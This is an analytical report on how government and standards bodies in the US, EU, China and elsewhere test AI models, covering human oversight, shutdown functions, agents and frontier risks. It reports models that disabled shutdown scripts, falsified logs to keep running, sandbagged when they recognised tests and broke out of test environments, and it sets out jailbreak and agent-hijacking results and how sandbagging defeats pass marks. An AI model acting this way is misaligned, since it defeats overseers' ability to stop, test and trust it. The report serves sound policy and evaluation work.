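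An early example is the joint test of OpenAI's o1 that the American institute and its British counterpart published in December 2024. They tested the model before its release for its abilities in biology, cybersecurity and software development. The American team gave o1 40 public cybersecurity challenges. It solved 18 (45 per cent), while the best of the older comparison models solved 14 (35 per cent). With so few challenges, the result gives little indication of how far apart the models would be on others. The institutes called their findings preliminary.

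Chinese developers have no such agreements, but CAISI can test their models without permission if the developers publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. In September 2025 it tested three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek this way. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* concludes that they lagged behind American models in performance, cost, security and adoption. According to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*, CAISI compared them with four American models, including Anthropic's Opus 4 and models from OpenAI's GPT-5 series, on 19 benchmarks. The largest gaps were in software engineering and cybersecurity.

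BABL AI's *U.S. Evaluation Finds China’s DeepSeek AI Models Lagging, Risky* gives the main figures:

| What CAISI measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Agents hijacked by malicious instructions | DeepSeek's R1-0528 was 12 times as likely to follow them as the American models |
| Malicious requests answered after a jailbreak | 94% for DeepSeek's most secure model, 8% for the American models |
| Repetition of Chinese Communist Party narratives | Four times the American rate |
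| Cost at comparable performance | One American model was 35% cheaper on average |

A jailbreak is a way of wording a request to get around a model's training to refuse. The gap between 94 and 8 per cent is far too large to come from chance, though the exact figures depend on which jailbreak the testers chose. The hijacking figure is harder to interpret because "12 times" could mean 60 per cent against 5 or 1.2 per cent against 0.1, and a company deciding whether to use the model needs to know the actual rates.

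A model could pass China's own test and still do badly on CAISI's. GB/T 45654 requires a model to refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of questions it should refuse, but it doesn't require testers to add jailbreaks. The two governments also judge political answers by opposite criteria. A response that repeats Beijing's position on Taiwan would be acceptable under the Chinese standard, but CAISI could count it as a fault.

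CAISI's evaluation supports the American AI Action Plan, which aims to secure the country's lead in AI, so the centre has a stake in the comparison. The headline, which combines safety with price and popularity, calls for more caution than the individual measurements, which other laboratories can check by downloading the same DeepSeek models and repeating the tests.

The centre also works with private companies to build new benchmarks. DualChem, which it developed with the testing company Scale AI, has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale tested about 30 models, which typically answered about half the questions correctly. The best scored about 67 per cent, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). With 600 questions, the margin of error on that score is about 4 percentage points. Models that recognised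 a question as potentially dangerous still answered it in most cases. Scale keeps the questions private so that models can't learn them. Because the benchmark doesn't test whether novices can use the answers, it can only estimate uplift indirectly.

Since the summer of 2026 the government has had a broader, voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities, which followed the June executive order. Officials finalised it in August, weeks after AI agents had broken into companies' systems, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. They have not published it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Information found that the non-profit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the government in September, but that the administration then declined to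 hand over the key ones. Hiding the general method and the consequences of a bad result is harder to justify than keeping the test questions secret, for which there may be good reasons.

### Guidance without requirements

Supporters of voluntary guidance argue that the science of measuring AI is too immature for binding rules. Developers who run these tests also have trouble with them. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) warns that a safety claim is "only as sound as the eval behind it", and that good evaluations are hard to build. In comments on the first draft of AI 800-1, Abbate and Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), a trade group, praised NIST for admitting several problems, including that it is difficult to predict how a model will perform at a larger scale and that a high score for a dangerous ability doesn't show how likely anyone is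 to cause harm with it. The SIIA asked NIST to label practices as "aspirational" where no technical guidance existed.

A binding rule based on a poor test could do real damage. Companies would train their models to pass the test, and money spent on it would not go towards finding new dangers. A government that had written the test into law might take years to replace it. Agencies can issue guidance faster. Their advice on agent incidents came out about three months after reports that OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, much faster than JTC 21's work in Europe.

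But guidance can be slow. AI 800-1 has been through only two drafts since July 2024 and was still a draft in March 2026, according to an update to *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (Werner, 2024). Guidance also doesn't reliably change what companies do. Developers that already test carefully are the most likely to follow a voluntary practice, while one that is short of time or money can skip it without telling anyone. Vague guidance can even protect a company in court, since Texas offers a defence to those that substantially comply with the Generative AI Profile.

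Civil rights organisations welcomed AI 800-2 in their *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) and urged NIST to strengthen and expand it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the United States should not accept AI's high-stakes outputs entirely on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence".

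The argument that the science is too immature is strongest against pass marks for things like uplift, where even a careful study may leave a wide margin of error and nobody knows exactly how a score translates into harm. It is much weaker against requiring developers to disclose how they tested. Statisticians have long known how to calculate confidence intervals, and a company that has just run a test knows which model version, instructions and tools it used. A law could require developers to publish those details without specifying a benchmark or a passing score, and NIST could keep updating the recommended methods.

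## Human oversight, shutdown and AI agents

A standard needs three separate tests to establish whether people can supervise and stop an AI system. An equipment test checks that the stop function works when somebody uses it. Engineers have run such tests on emergency stops in trains and factory machines for generations. An operator test checks that the people on duty notice a problem, understand it and use the stop function in time. A behaviour test checks whether the model does anything to prevent or escape a stop.

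### Article 14 and Europe's draft on oversight

Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output, and disregard, override or reverse that output. They must also be able to stop the system in a safe state, with a "stop" button or something similar. A developer can build oversight measures into the system or specify ones for the customer to carry out. Article 26 gives customers their own duties, such as suspending use if a risk or malfunction arises, according to the German engineering association VDE.

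prEN 18229-3 is now the part of JTC 21's trustworthiness framework that turns Article 14 of the EU AI Act, on human oversight, into technical requirements. The *Human oversight guideline* (2025) from AESIA, Spain's AI regulator, still listed human oversight under Part 1 in December 2025. DIN took public comments on the Part 3 draft in Germany until 7 October.

Part 1, on logging, is also relevant to stopping a system. Under the draft that CEN sent out for comment, a system "shall" be able to record events automatically throughout its life. An event can be an expected change that doesn't happen, so a stop command that has no effect counts as one. If a possible harm is irreversible, the developer must keep the logs until people can identify the harm and attribute it. Such logs help investigators find out why a stop command failed, but don't ensure that later commands will work.

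An invented example shows what Part 3 has to deal with. A water company uses an AI system to set the chlorine dose in a town's drinking water, which the Act would treat as high-risk if the system is a safety component. After a bad command, unsafe water would reach the first houses in 6 minutes. The alarm sounds after 1 minute, and once somebody presses the stop button, the pumps take a minute and a half to return to a safe setting. The time left for the operator is

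6 − 1 − 1.5 = 3.5 minutes.

For the equipment test, an engineer presses the button ten times and checks that the pumps reach the safe setting within 90 seconds. The system would pass even if the control room were normally empty. For the operator test, the company could stage the fault in a simulator on 20 night shifts, with other alarms going off on some of them. If operators stop the system in time on 17 shifts, the measured success rate is 85 per cent, but with so few trials the true rate could be from about 62 to 97 per cent. Even 20 successes out of 20 would be consistent with a failure rate of nearly 14 per cent. To show with 95 per cent confidence that operators fail less than 1 per cent of the time, the company would need about 300 successes in a row.

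Part 3 has clauses on much of this. DIN sells the draft but publishes its table of contents for free, and the headings include "Reaction timeframe", "Overload and conflict" and "Technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention". The last matters for systems that act faster than anyone can respond. The draft also divides oversight measures into continuous monitoring, intervention after an alert, and retrospective review. Retrospective review suits only decisions that people can still reverse, such as a rejected job application.

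The only heading that mentions testing concerns automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's output over their own judgement. The Act only requires that overseers can remain aware of this tendency, so a test would go further than the law. A developer could show operators the same readings with and without the system's advice. If they spot 90 per cent of dangerous readings on their own but only 70 per cent when the system wrongly marks them as safe, its advice has made them worse supervisors. The clause takes up less than a page, so it probably doesn't specify how many operators to test or how large a drop is acceptable.

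Another clause sets requirements for the disregard, override, reverse and "safe state transition" functions, which are well suited to equipment tests. No heading covers a timed test of people using the stop function. Unless the text under "Reaction timeframe" includes one, the water company could calculate its 3.5 minutes, record why it expects operators to manage in that time, and never test whether they can. The quality of the evidence would then depend mostly on the developer, as it does in prEN 18228, the draft on risk management.

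### The ISO/IEC model of control

SC 42 has described how control works in more detail than JTC 21 could in its 13 pages of requirements. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (TS 8200, 2024) treats a controllable AI system as two systems, one that does the AI's work and one that allows control. It defines the "controller" as an "authorized human or another external agent", so a second program can be the controller. This makes sense when a fault does damage in milliseconds, but it also means that a system can be controllable in the ISO/IEC sense even if no person can stop it.

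A system is controllable if it shows its state to the controller well enough for the controller to act, and if it accepts and carries out the controller's instructions. In the waterworks, the display of the current dose helps meet the first condition and the stop button helps meet the second. The button is a "control point", and the "span of control" is all the points an operator can use for a given purpose. An operator who can stop the pumps but can't close the chlorine valve may have too small a span to prevent harm.

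In a transfer of control, one controller releases the control points ("disengagement") and another takes them over ("engagement"), sometimes with a confirmation. The transfer only changes who holds the controls, and the new controller still has to use them. The transfer is dangerous if the automatic controller has let go and the operator doesn't yet know it, or if both send commands at once. TS 8200 has a clause on this uncertainty, and others on the cost of control and of its transfer, which includes time and energy. The introduction describes a good transfer as one within "reasonable" limits on such things, but gives no figure.

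The specification says a stop should bring the system to a safe state, defined as one that neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control. It classes every uncertain state as unsafe. Switching a system off is often unsafe. If the operator cut power to the chlorine pumps, for example, the town would get untreated water. A system can work exactly as specified and still be in an unsafe state, so a normal performance report isn't evidence of safety.

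For an agent that moves money, stopping halfway could be worse than finishing. TS 8200 defines an "atomic operation" as one that is certain to be performed either completely or not at all. A designer could make each bank transfer atomic, so that a stop never takes money out of one account without putting it in the other. But if someone stops an agent after it has paid 120 of 200 invoices, the stop doesn't reverse those 120 payments. The specification recommends carefully considering irreversible side effects.

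TS 8200's chapter on verification covers functional tests, which check that a control does what it should, and non-functional tests, which normally cover qualities such as speed and reliability. Developers then validate the system, and can do so again retrospectively. According to the specification, they "should" identify the states a system needs to be able to reach and test that it reaches them. The document includes a clause of requirements but describes itself as primarily guidance, and its examples of test records are in informative annexes. SC 42 is also working on a general guide to human oversight, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2025), whose title also uses the word "guidance".

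Deep learning limits what any of these tests can show. TS 8200 acknowledges that a deep learning system may always have states that nobody has identified, because developers can't determine all its outputs in advance. They can test stopping the system in the states they know about, and then try to reach as many others as possible.

The specification comes closest to the fears of alignment researchers when it defines an "out of control state", an unsafe state in which the system "cannot listen for or execute feasible control instructions". The reasons it lists include broken communications, limited resources, security and "system defection", which probably means a defect. The definition covers a system that is unable to obey, but does not clearly cover one that receives a command it could carry out and does something else.

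### China's rules for agents

Chinese committees are writing rules specifically for AI agents, including a national standard that would be mandatory. Xinhua's *全球首部智能体安全强制性国家标准正式立项* (2026) reports that the standards administration approved work on the standard in July and that China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms company, is among the lead drafters. SESEC reports that TC260's working group on AI, WG9, met in the spring and discussed what the standard should contain.

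TC260 is handling agents' use of data in a separate proposal. It has also published a guide on deploying agents (MLex, *China issues new guidelines on deployment, use of AI agents*, 2026) and consulted on a guide to how agents interact (MLex, *China seeks views on AI agent interaction security standard*, 2026).

| Document | Status | For whom | Main controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic security requirements for agent applications | Mandatory standard, in drafting | Manufacturers, developers and operators of agents for the public | Limits on permissions and tools, human intervention in high-risk operations, logs, blocking of anomalies, emergency shutdown |
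| Data processing by agents | Proposed national standard | Organisations that develop or run agents | Checks at run time, verification by two people where necessary |
| Deployment and use of agents | Practice guide, issued 1 July 2026 | People and organisations that use agents | Security assessment before use, hardening, permission controls, data erasure |
| Interaction between agents | Draft practice guide, comments closed 12 August 2026 | Providers of agents and tools | Identity checks, access control, rules for calling tools |

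According to Xinhua, the mandatory standard should turn broad safety limits into technical requirements that testers can check. Emergency shutdown could easily become one of these requirements. For example, a clause might require that after a user presses "stop", a phone agent starts no new actions and ends all running ones within two seconds, in each of 500 trials. SESEC's outline doesn't include a time limit or a number of trials, but the drafters may still add them.

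Human intervention in high-risk operations depends on what counts as high-risk. If a shopping agent has to ask before each of 200 actions a day, its user will soon approve everything without reading. An agent that has to ask only before payments above 1,000 yuan could make ten payments of 900 yuan without asking. A good test would include operations that are harmless individually but risky together, and would measure both whether the agent asks for approval and how often users approve bad requests.

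The data-processing proposal has a stronger safeguard for critical infrastructure, state bodies and automated high-risk operations. It would require two people to verify an operation "where necessary". Suppose each reviewer misses 20 per cent of harmful operations. If they work independently, both miss only 4 per cent. But if the second reviewer sees the first one's approval and half the time agrees without looking, the share that gets past both is

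0.2 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 12 per cent.

Article 14 of the AI Act has a similar two-person rule, with exceptions, for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a suspect's face in a crowd. JTC 21's draft has a clause on keeping the two reviewers independent. SESEC doesn't mention independence in its account of the Chinese proposal.

The proposal would also require the system to check an agent's actions against what the user has authorised whenever the agent retrieves data, calls a tool or writes to its long-term memory. These checks can stop a forbidden action even if no person is watching, which makes them more useful than a shutdown button for fast, routine mistakes.

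The two practice guides have less force because TC260's practice guides are not national standards. MLex writes that the deployment guide "requires" a security assessment, but USITO's *TC260 Released Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guideline* describes the guide's purpose as supporting people and organisations. The deployment guide is also aimed at users of agents rather than the companies that build them, and users can limit an agent's permissions but can do little if the developer left out a stop function.

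Agents are harder to stop when they interact. If a phone agent asks a travel company's agent to book a hotel, and that agent asks a payment agent to pay, switching off the phone agent may leave the other two running. The draft covers identity fraud, unauthorised access and "cascading hallucinations", in which one agent invents a fact and others act on it. The topics MLex lists don't include passing a stop command down the chain.

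Some participants in WG9's discussions objected to a mandatory standard, arguing that "intelligent agent" had no clear definition, that the technology was immature, and that binding rules could hold back innovation. Three government agencies have since defined the term, describing agents in May as systems with autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction and execution, according to Zhao Jingwu's *合理配置智能体应用中网络安全保护义务* (2026) in the newspaper Legal Daily.

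That definition leaves borderline cases. A chatbot that remembers its users and searches the web has all five abilities to some degree. The scope in SESEC's outline is easier to apply because it depends on whether an application can call tools to carry out operations for a user, which an inspector can check. Xinhua describes the standard as covering products for the public, so it would miss agents that a company runs only for itself. These include an AI developer's own research agents, which may have access to the company's most valuable code and computers.

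The complaint that the rules are premature has some merit. Zhao favours governing agents' security but acknowledges that their technology, business models and division of labour have not settled. A mandatory standard that fixed one way of identifying agents could be out of date within a year, and companies that had switched to a newer method would be breaking the law. The complaint is much weaker against emergency shutdown rules, because users will need to be able to stop agents however agents change, and a time limit for stopping them doesn't dictate a design.

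Companies are already making similar promises voluntarily. In November 2026, 20 organisations including Huawei, Tencent and Alibaba launched a pledge on agents. It covers monitoring agents while they run, cutting them off automatically after anomalies and preventing "loss of control" over their behaviour, according to Cui Shuang's *热点回应丨智能体安全互联有了自律公约* (2026) in Science and Technology Daily. A Tencent vice-president told the paper that people should be able to monitor an agent, intervene and halt it at any point. The government may eventually check such promises, because its new five-year plan for digital technology calls for better assessment and filing of agents.

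### Testing whether a model avoids being stopped

All these controls treat the AI as equipment. To test the emergency stop on a factory press, engineers only need to check the button, the wiring and the brake, because the press has no awareness of the stop. But an agent built on a language model may read that somebody plans to shut it down, and may have tools that can affect the shutdown.

Suppose the water company replaces its controller with such an agent, which can write and run programs on the plant's computers. Testers build a simulated plant and give the agent a week-long task, with the permissions it would have in real use. They run the test 1,000 times. In half the runs, the agent's inbox contains a message about the operators' plan to shut it down before it finishes. In the other half, the message is about something else. Testers count the runs in which the agent disables the shutdown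 program, copies itself elsewhere, alters the logs or misleads the operator.

If the agent interferes in 6 of the 500 runs with the warning and in none of the others, the difference is unlikely to be chance. At that rate of 1.2 per cent, an agent that operators shut down once a day would almost certainly interfere at least once in a year. An ordinary equipment test could easily miss this, because the engineer presses the button without warning and the agent has no opportunity to prepare. Even if the agent interfered just as often during that test, 50 stops in a row would all succeed about 55 per cent of the time.

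Researchers at China Mobile and a Beijing university found that agents falsified logs and hid errors to keep operating when they might be shut down, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026). China Mobile is one of the companies leading work on China's mandatory standard, so it has evidence from its own staff that shutdown functions may fail and logs may be false.

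The best argument against a compulsory behaviour test is that good equipment makes it unnecessary, and this is convincing for a system that ranks CVs or sets a chlorine dose within fixed limits. If the stop switch cuts power from outside, the logs are on a computer the system can't reach, and it has no permission to start copies of itself, its response to a shutdown message hardly matters. The argument is weaker for an agent that manages a company's computers, because the permissions it needs for its work may also let it interfere with these controls. The agent can also give the operator a false report that all is well, which leaves the operator no reason to use the stop switch.

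Judging by the published texts, contents lists and summaries, no document from the five committees requires developers to run a behaviour test of this kind. Article 14 is the closest legal requirement, since people can't "effectively" oversee a system that evades them. But neither Article 14 nor any heading in prEN 18229-3 mentions evasion. TS 8200 covers tests of controls, and SESEC's outline of the Chinese standard lists functions an agent must have. In Russia, the nearest standard in TC 164's catalogue covers AI that stops other machines. Voluntary American advice on agent incidents, which NIST's testing centre helped write, recommends red-teaming the controls on an agent.

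There may soon be a standard that could include a requirement to test human oversight or shutdown. According to Concordia AI, which is itself a member of WG9, TC260 has published a 90-page report on agents that describes 11 threats and mentions "system intervention mechanisms", and one of the eight standards it proposes would cover security testing and evaluation. Separately, *Security Evaluation Benchmark for AI Agents* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2026), by engineers at China Mobile, suggests 55 measures for agents' security, with tests that pit attackers against defenders. It is an individual proposal to an internet standards body, and nobody has to follow it.

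The testing standard could require developers to test any agent with enough access to affect its own shutdown for signs that it interferes, and to report the scenarios, permissions, number of runs and results. A pass mark would be harder to justify for now. If an agent never interfered in 500 runs, testers could be 95 per cent confident that it would interfere less than about 0.6 per cent of the time, but only in the situations they simulated.

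## Where weapons, deception and loss of control appear

No standard from the five bodies specifically requires a developer to test whether its model can help somebody make a biological weapon or break into a computer system. None specifically requires tests for deception, self-replication, loss of control or automated AI research, in which AI systems design and train better AI systems. Researchers worry about automated research because new models could then arrive faster than people can check them. Several documents name these risks, and a few recommend tests. The strongest text, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, commits the companies that sign it to testing, but it comes from outside the five bodies.

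Searching the documents by keyword gives misleading results. JTC 21's cybersecurity draft covers many kinds of attack, but only attacks on AI systems, so a model that is excellent at attacking other computers could still meet its requirements. "Loss of control" is even less reliable as a search term, because in TC260's frameworks it also covers terrorists obtaining knowledge about weapons and a single robot malfunctioning in a warehouse fleet.

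### The sentence that disappeared from China's standard

China's main standard for generative AI once had a sentence about frontier risks. TC260-003, the February 2024 technical document that the national standard grew out of, told providers to pay close attention to the long-term risks of generative AI. It told them to be cautious about AI that might be able to deceive humans, replicate itself or modify itself, and to focus on the danger that people could use generative AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons.

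CSET's translation uses "shall" in this sentence, which is in the binding part of the document, but the sentence only mentioned the risks. It asked providers for caution, which an inspector couldn't have checked. The document set question banks and pass marks for political content and discrimination, but it required no questions about weapons and no experiments on whether a model deceives people.

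China's 2025 national standard, issued by the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, has no such sentence, and its 31 risks include none of the six. The closest are the promotion of terrorism and harm to national security. Providers must also make their models refuse questions that are "obviously extreme". That rule would cover a request for help with a terrorist attack, but it might not cover a question about purifying a bacterial toxin, which can look like ordinary biochemistry. A developer may add weapons questions to its question bank under one of these headings, but it can conform without them.

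Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* observes that the final standards kept the 2024 drafts' focus on current harms. The sentence therefore probably disappeared within a few months of its publication. One plausible reason is that the drafters were writing an assessment method for each requirement and had no way to assess caution. That would explain why they cut the words about self-replication, which no set of questions and answers can test. It wouldn't explain why they cut the words about weapons and malware. The standard's refusal test measures whether a model refuses dangerous requests, so the drafters could have required questions on both.

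### The three Chinese frameworks

TC260 now covers these risks in a separate series, the AI Safety Governance Framework, which it has published every September since 2024. The frameworks list risks and recommend countermeasures, but they aren't standards and nobody has to follow them.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) warns that AI could greatly reduce the skill a non-expert needs to design, make and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It also covers automated cyber attacks and AI that acquires outside resources, replicates itself, becomes self-aware, seeks power and tries to seize control from humans. The framework lists this loss-of-control risk under "ethical risks", after discrimination and changing attitudes to employment and fertility.

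Version 1.0 recommends two main measures against weapons. Developers should exclude sensitive data about weapons from training and get better at tracing what people ultimately use an AI system for. An inspector could check whether a developer had excluded the data, but the framework gives no sample size or limit. TC260 has set both for illegal content in training data.

Version 2.0 of September 2025 explains the weapons problem better. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes it as perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that training a modern model inevitably takes in knowledge with both peaceful and military uses. Version 2.0 warns that terrorists could obtain such knowledge through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents while it answers. One of its countermeasures is again to exclude sensitive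 training data, but this doesn't cover documents the model finds later. A developer would also have to control what the model can search and test what it does with the results.

To address loss of control, version 2.0 recommends that humans make the final decision at critical stages, with "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for extreme situations. Engineers can test these stop functions like any other equipment. Sheehan and Singer say political content still comes first in China's binding rules, and they don't expect that to change.

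TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) is much more specific about how models misbehave. It lists models obtaining permissions and resources without authorisation, getting around safeguards, deceiving evaluators, hiding their real abilities and refusing users' instructions. A box describes reported cases in which some models, when told to shut down, changed or disabled the shutdown script and kept working. Others detected that they were being tested and deliberately did worse, or concealed what they had done, to get a more favourable result. Still others broke out of an isolated test environment and into real systems to raise their scores.

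Researchers could count each of these behaviours in an experiment, so the box is a better starting point for a test standard than the 2024 sentence. The framework also notes that such behaviour threatens the validity of safety evaluations. That applies to TC260's own standard, where reaching the 90 per cent pass mark is weak evidence of safety if a model behaves better whenever it recognises a test question.

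On automated research, the preface says that AI already shows signs of improving itself at an accelerating pace, and that people need to watch whether its speed and direction exceed what they can foresee and control. Another passage calls for work on shared international principles for catastrophic risks. The framework also has a nine-page appendix on managing the risks of agents.

Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that TC260 prepared version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework with research institutes and companies, under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China. The next day, a Foreign Ministry spokesman pointed to the new framework when a journalist asked about AI and biological weapons, according to the business news site Yicai. The framework isn't mandatory, but it serves as a benchmark that regulators may follow when they supervise products, according to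 Wen Yuheng of the China University of Political Science and Law in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026).

Parts of the frameworks become standards. Sheehan and Singer report that TC260 published a plan of the standards needed to carry out version 1.0 four months after releasing it, and invited organisations to help draft a standard on grading AI risks ten days after releasing version 2.0. The grades would depend on how intelligent a system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it. A grading standard wouldn't require tests for deception, but a later document could require tests for systems in the highest grade.

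### What WG9 plans to write

TC260's new working group on AI, WG9, would be the natural place for tests of weapons risks, deception and loss of control. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that TC260 announced the group on 20 March 2026, with Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Lab, as chair. At its first meeting, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and for countries to explore recognising each other's evaluation results.

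The six priorities that TC260 published for 2026 two weeks later are less ambitious:

- classifying and grading the security of AI applications
- assessing how mature an organisation's AI security is
- human-like chatbots
- agents
- guardrails
- data security and personal information.

None of them tests for weapons assistance, deception or self-replication. The work on agents and guardrails could include such a test. TC260's 90-page report on agents recommends limits on their autonomy but deals mainly with near-term problems such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools, according to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*.

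WG9 could build on work at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry where Wei Kai, one of WG9's vice-chairs, works. In February CAICT added "frontier safety" to its benchmark, with tests for deception, loss of control, self-awareness and misuse in dangerous fields. But the test categories it announced for the first half of 2026 cover only part of that list, and Concordia AI says it is unclear when the rest will follow.

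### Europe's code of practice

JTC 21 doesn't cover biological weapons because the European Commission's standardisation request is about high-risk systems, such as hiring software. The AI Act deals with these weapons under its rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the most capable ones. Article 55 requires providers to evaluate these models with "standardised protocols and tools", including adversarial testing, but the Commission hasn't asked JTC 21 to write any such protocols.

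The code of practice fills some of this gap. Independent experts appointed by the Commission, including Yoshua Bengio, led the drafting of its safety and security chapter over nine months, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's online edition, *Safety & Security Chapter*. The chapter names four systemic risks that every signatory has to assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Its description of loss of control includes deception, self-replication and the autonomous creation or improvement of AI models, so all six risks appear in the chapter.

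A signatory first has to decide how much risk it will accept, using "tiers" defined mainly by what a model can do. For cyber offence, one tier might be the ability to break into a small firm's network without human help. The signatory then has to run model evaluations that are at least state of the art. The chapter's examples include benchmarks, red teaming, simulations and experiments on whether a model helps people do something dangerous. Outside evaluators also have to test the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find a qualified evaluator. If the risk is unacceptable, the company has to reduce it before going ahead.

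This test requirement has no pass mark. If the company builds 20 simulated networks and its model breaks into three, whether that is too many depends on the limit the company set, much as in JTC 21's draft on risk management. But unlike a developer of hiring software, the company also has to report its evaluations and reasoning to the EU's AI Office around the time of release.

Signatories' obligations under the code also grow as testing improves. The code defines state of the art as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice", as quoted by METR (2025), an American non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities. JTC 21's definition lets developers skip methods that are still experimental. Nearly all deception tests are experimental, so the choice of definition could determine whether a company runs any.

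A company can still run a weak version of a required test. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how a developer could write the code's commitments into its own policy, but leaves placeholders for the company's decisions. Signing the code is also voluntary. A company that refuses must still meet Article 55, but it can propose its own way of doing so.

### American guidance and a new project

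NIST's draft on misuse, AI 800-1, has the five bodies' most detailed advice on weapons and cyber attacks. It recommends that developers estimate a model's dangerous abilities before training it, protect it from theft, measure the risk of misuse, and release it only once that risk is under control. Red teams should try to get past the safeguards as a real attacker would. The second draft has separate guidance for chemical and biological misuse and for cyber misuse. It also asks developers to consider how much more a model would help an attacker than other tools would, such as a search engine.

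The draft recommends all of this without requiring it, and sets no limit on how much help is too much. It also excludes four of the six risks because it covers only misuse, which involves a person who wants to do harm. A model that deceives its testers or copies itself to another server without anyone asking it to falls outside the guidance. NIST touches on that problem in its joint advice on red-teaming the controls on agents.

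A more formal document may come from the InterNational Committee for Information Technology Standards (INCITS), a private American standards developer. In June 2026 it invited people to join a project, INCITS 594202x, that would produce a framework for managing the "unique risks" of the most advanced general-purpose systems. ANSI's announcement, *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), names advanced cyber and biological threats. It doesn't mention deception or loss of control, although it quotes Rohit Israni, chair of INCITS's AI committee, referring to "increasingly autonomous" systems.

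Judging by its title, the project will set out how a company should manage risk and may not include test methods. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, publicly supports it. Those companies know the most about testing such models, but they would also have to follow the resulting standard, and a framework of procedures would cost them much less than a limit on what a model may do.

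### The six risks side by side

SC 42 and TC 164 add little. SC 42's specification on controllability recommends testing whether a system obeys its operator, and the proposal for testing text generators lists none of the six risks. At TC 164, slides from 2019 mentioned "risks of loss of control", but no standard appears to cover them, judging by titles and subjects.

In the table, "advised" marks a process or test that the document only recommends. A dash means that the document doesn't name the risk. For SC 42 and TC 164, the dashes are based mostly on each document's scope and subject.

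| Document | Biological and chemical weapons | Cyber attack | Deception | Self-replication | Loss of control | Automated AI research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TC260-003 (2024) | Mention | Mention | Mention | Mention | – | Mention (self-modification) |
| GB/T 45654-2025 | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| TC260's frameworks | Advised process | Mention | Mention | Mention | Advised process | Mention |
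| JTC 21's drafts | – | – | – | – | Process requirement (oversight and stop functions) | – |
| SC 42's documents | – | – | – | – | Advised test (stop functions) | – |
| TC 164's catalogue | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| NIST AI 800-1 (draft) | Advised test | Advised test | Outside its subject | Outside its subject | Outside its subject | Outside its subject |
| EU code of practice | Test requirement | Test requirement | Part of loss of control | Part of loss of control | Test requirement | Part of loss of control |

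No cell in the table contains a pass mark. The code's test requirements bind only its signatories. They are looser for deception, self-replication and automated research, because a signatory can assess loss of control without testing each one separately.

### Are the tests ready?

Cyber attack is the easiest of the six to test, because a model either gets into the target or it doesn't, but the test is hard to run safely. Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee list "enforceable containment" and independent verification of safety claims among the gaps in regulation.

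These incidents are a reason for caution about making every developer run such tests, since a small company may contain them even less well, but they are a better reason for a standard on containment. Before each test, a committee could require somebody outside the test team to confirm that the model can't reach the internet. Engineers have known for decades how to isolate a computer, and an inspector could check the record of each confirmation.

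Weapons tests are harder to interpret. Testers can't let volunteers make a pathogen to find out whether a model helps, so they use harmless tasks or written questions. Both measure only roughly how much a model helps. A committee would therefore struggle to defend any particular pass mark, but it could still require the test.

Tests for dangerous abilities also reward a lack of effort. A developer that wants a high accuracy score has every reason to get the best out of its model. If a high score means that it can't release the model, it does better by testing badly. Suppose a model succeeds at a hacking task on one attempt in ten. A tester who allows one attempt per task will measure 10 per cent, while one who allows ten will measure

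1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65 per cent.

With a limit of 20 per cent, the first tester would pass the model and the second would fail it. A standard would have to specify the number of attempts, the tools and the time allowed, or at least require a serious effort, as the code of practice does.

With deception, the model itself may spoil the measurement. Say a model can do 60 per cent of a set of dangerous tasks and the developer's limit is 50. If it recognises 70 per cent of the tasks as tests, and holds back on those so that it completes only 30 per cent of them, its score will be

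0.7 × 30 + 0.3 × 60 = 39 per cent,

and it will pass. Testers can look for this by reading the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that this is getting less dependable. Frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and they have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. The institute doesn't think other methods can fully replace it yet.

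A bad result from a deception test is much more informative than a good one. If a model disables its shutdown script in a simulation, the developer has learned something important. If it doesn't, the model may be safe or may have noticed the simulation, so using a pass mark would mean accepting an inconclusive result as proof of safety.

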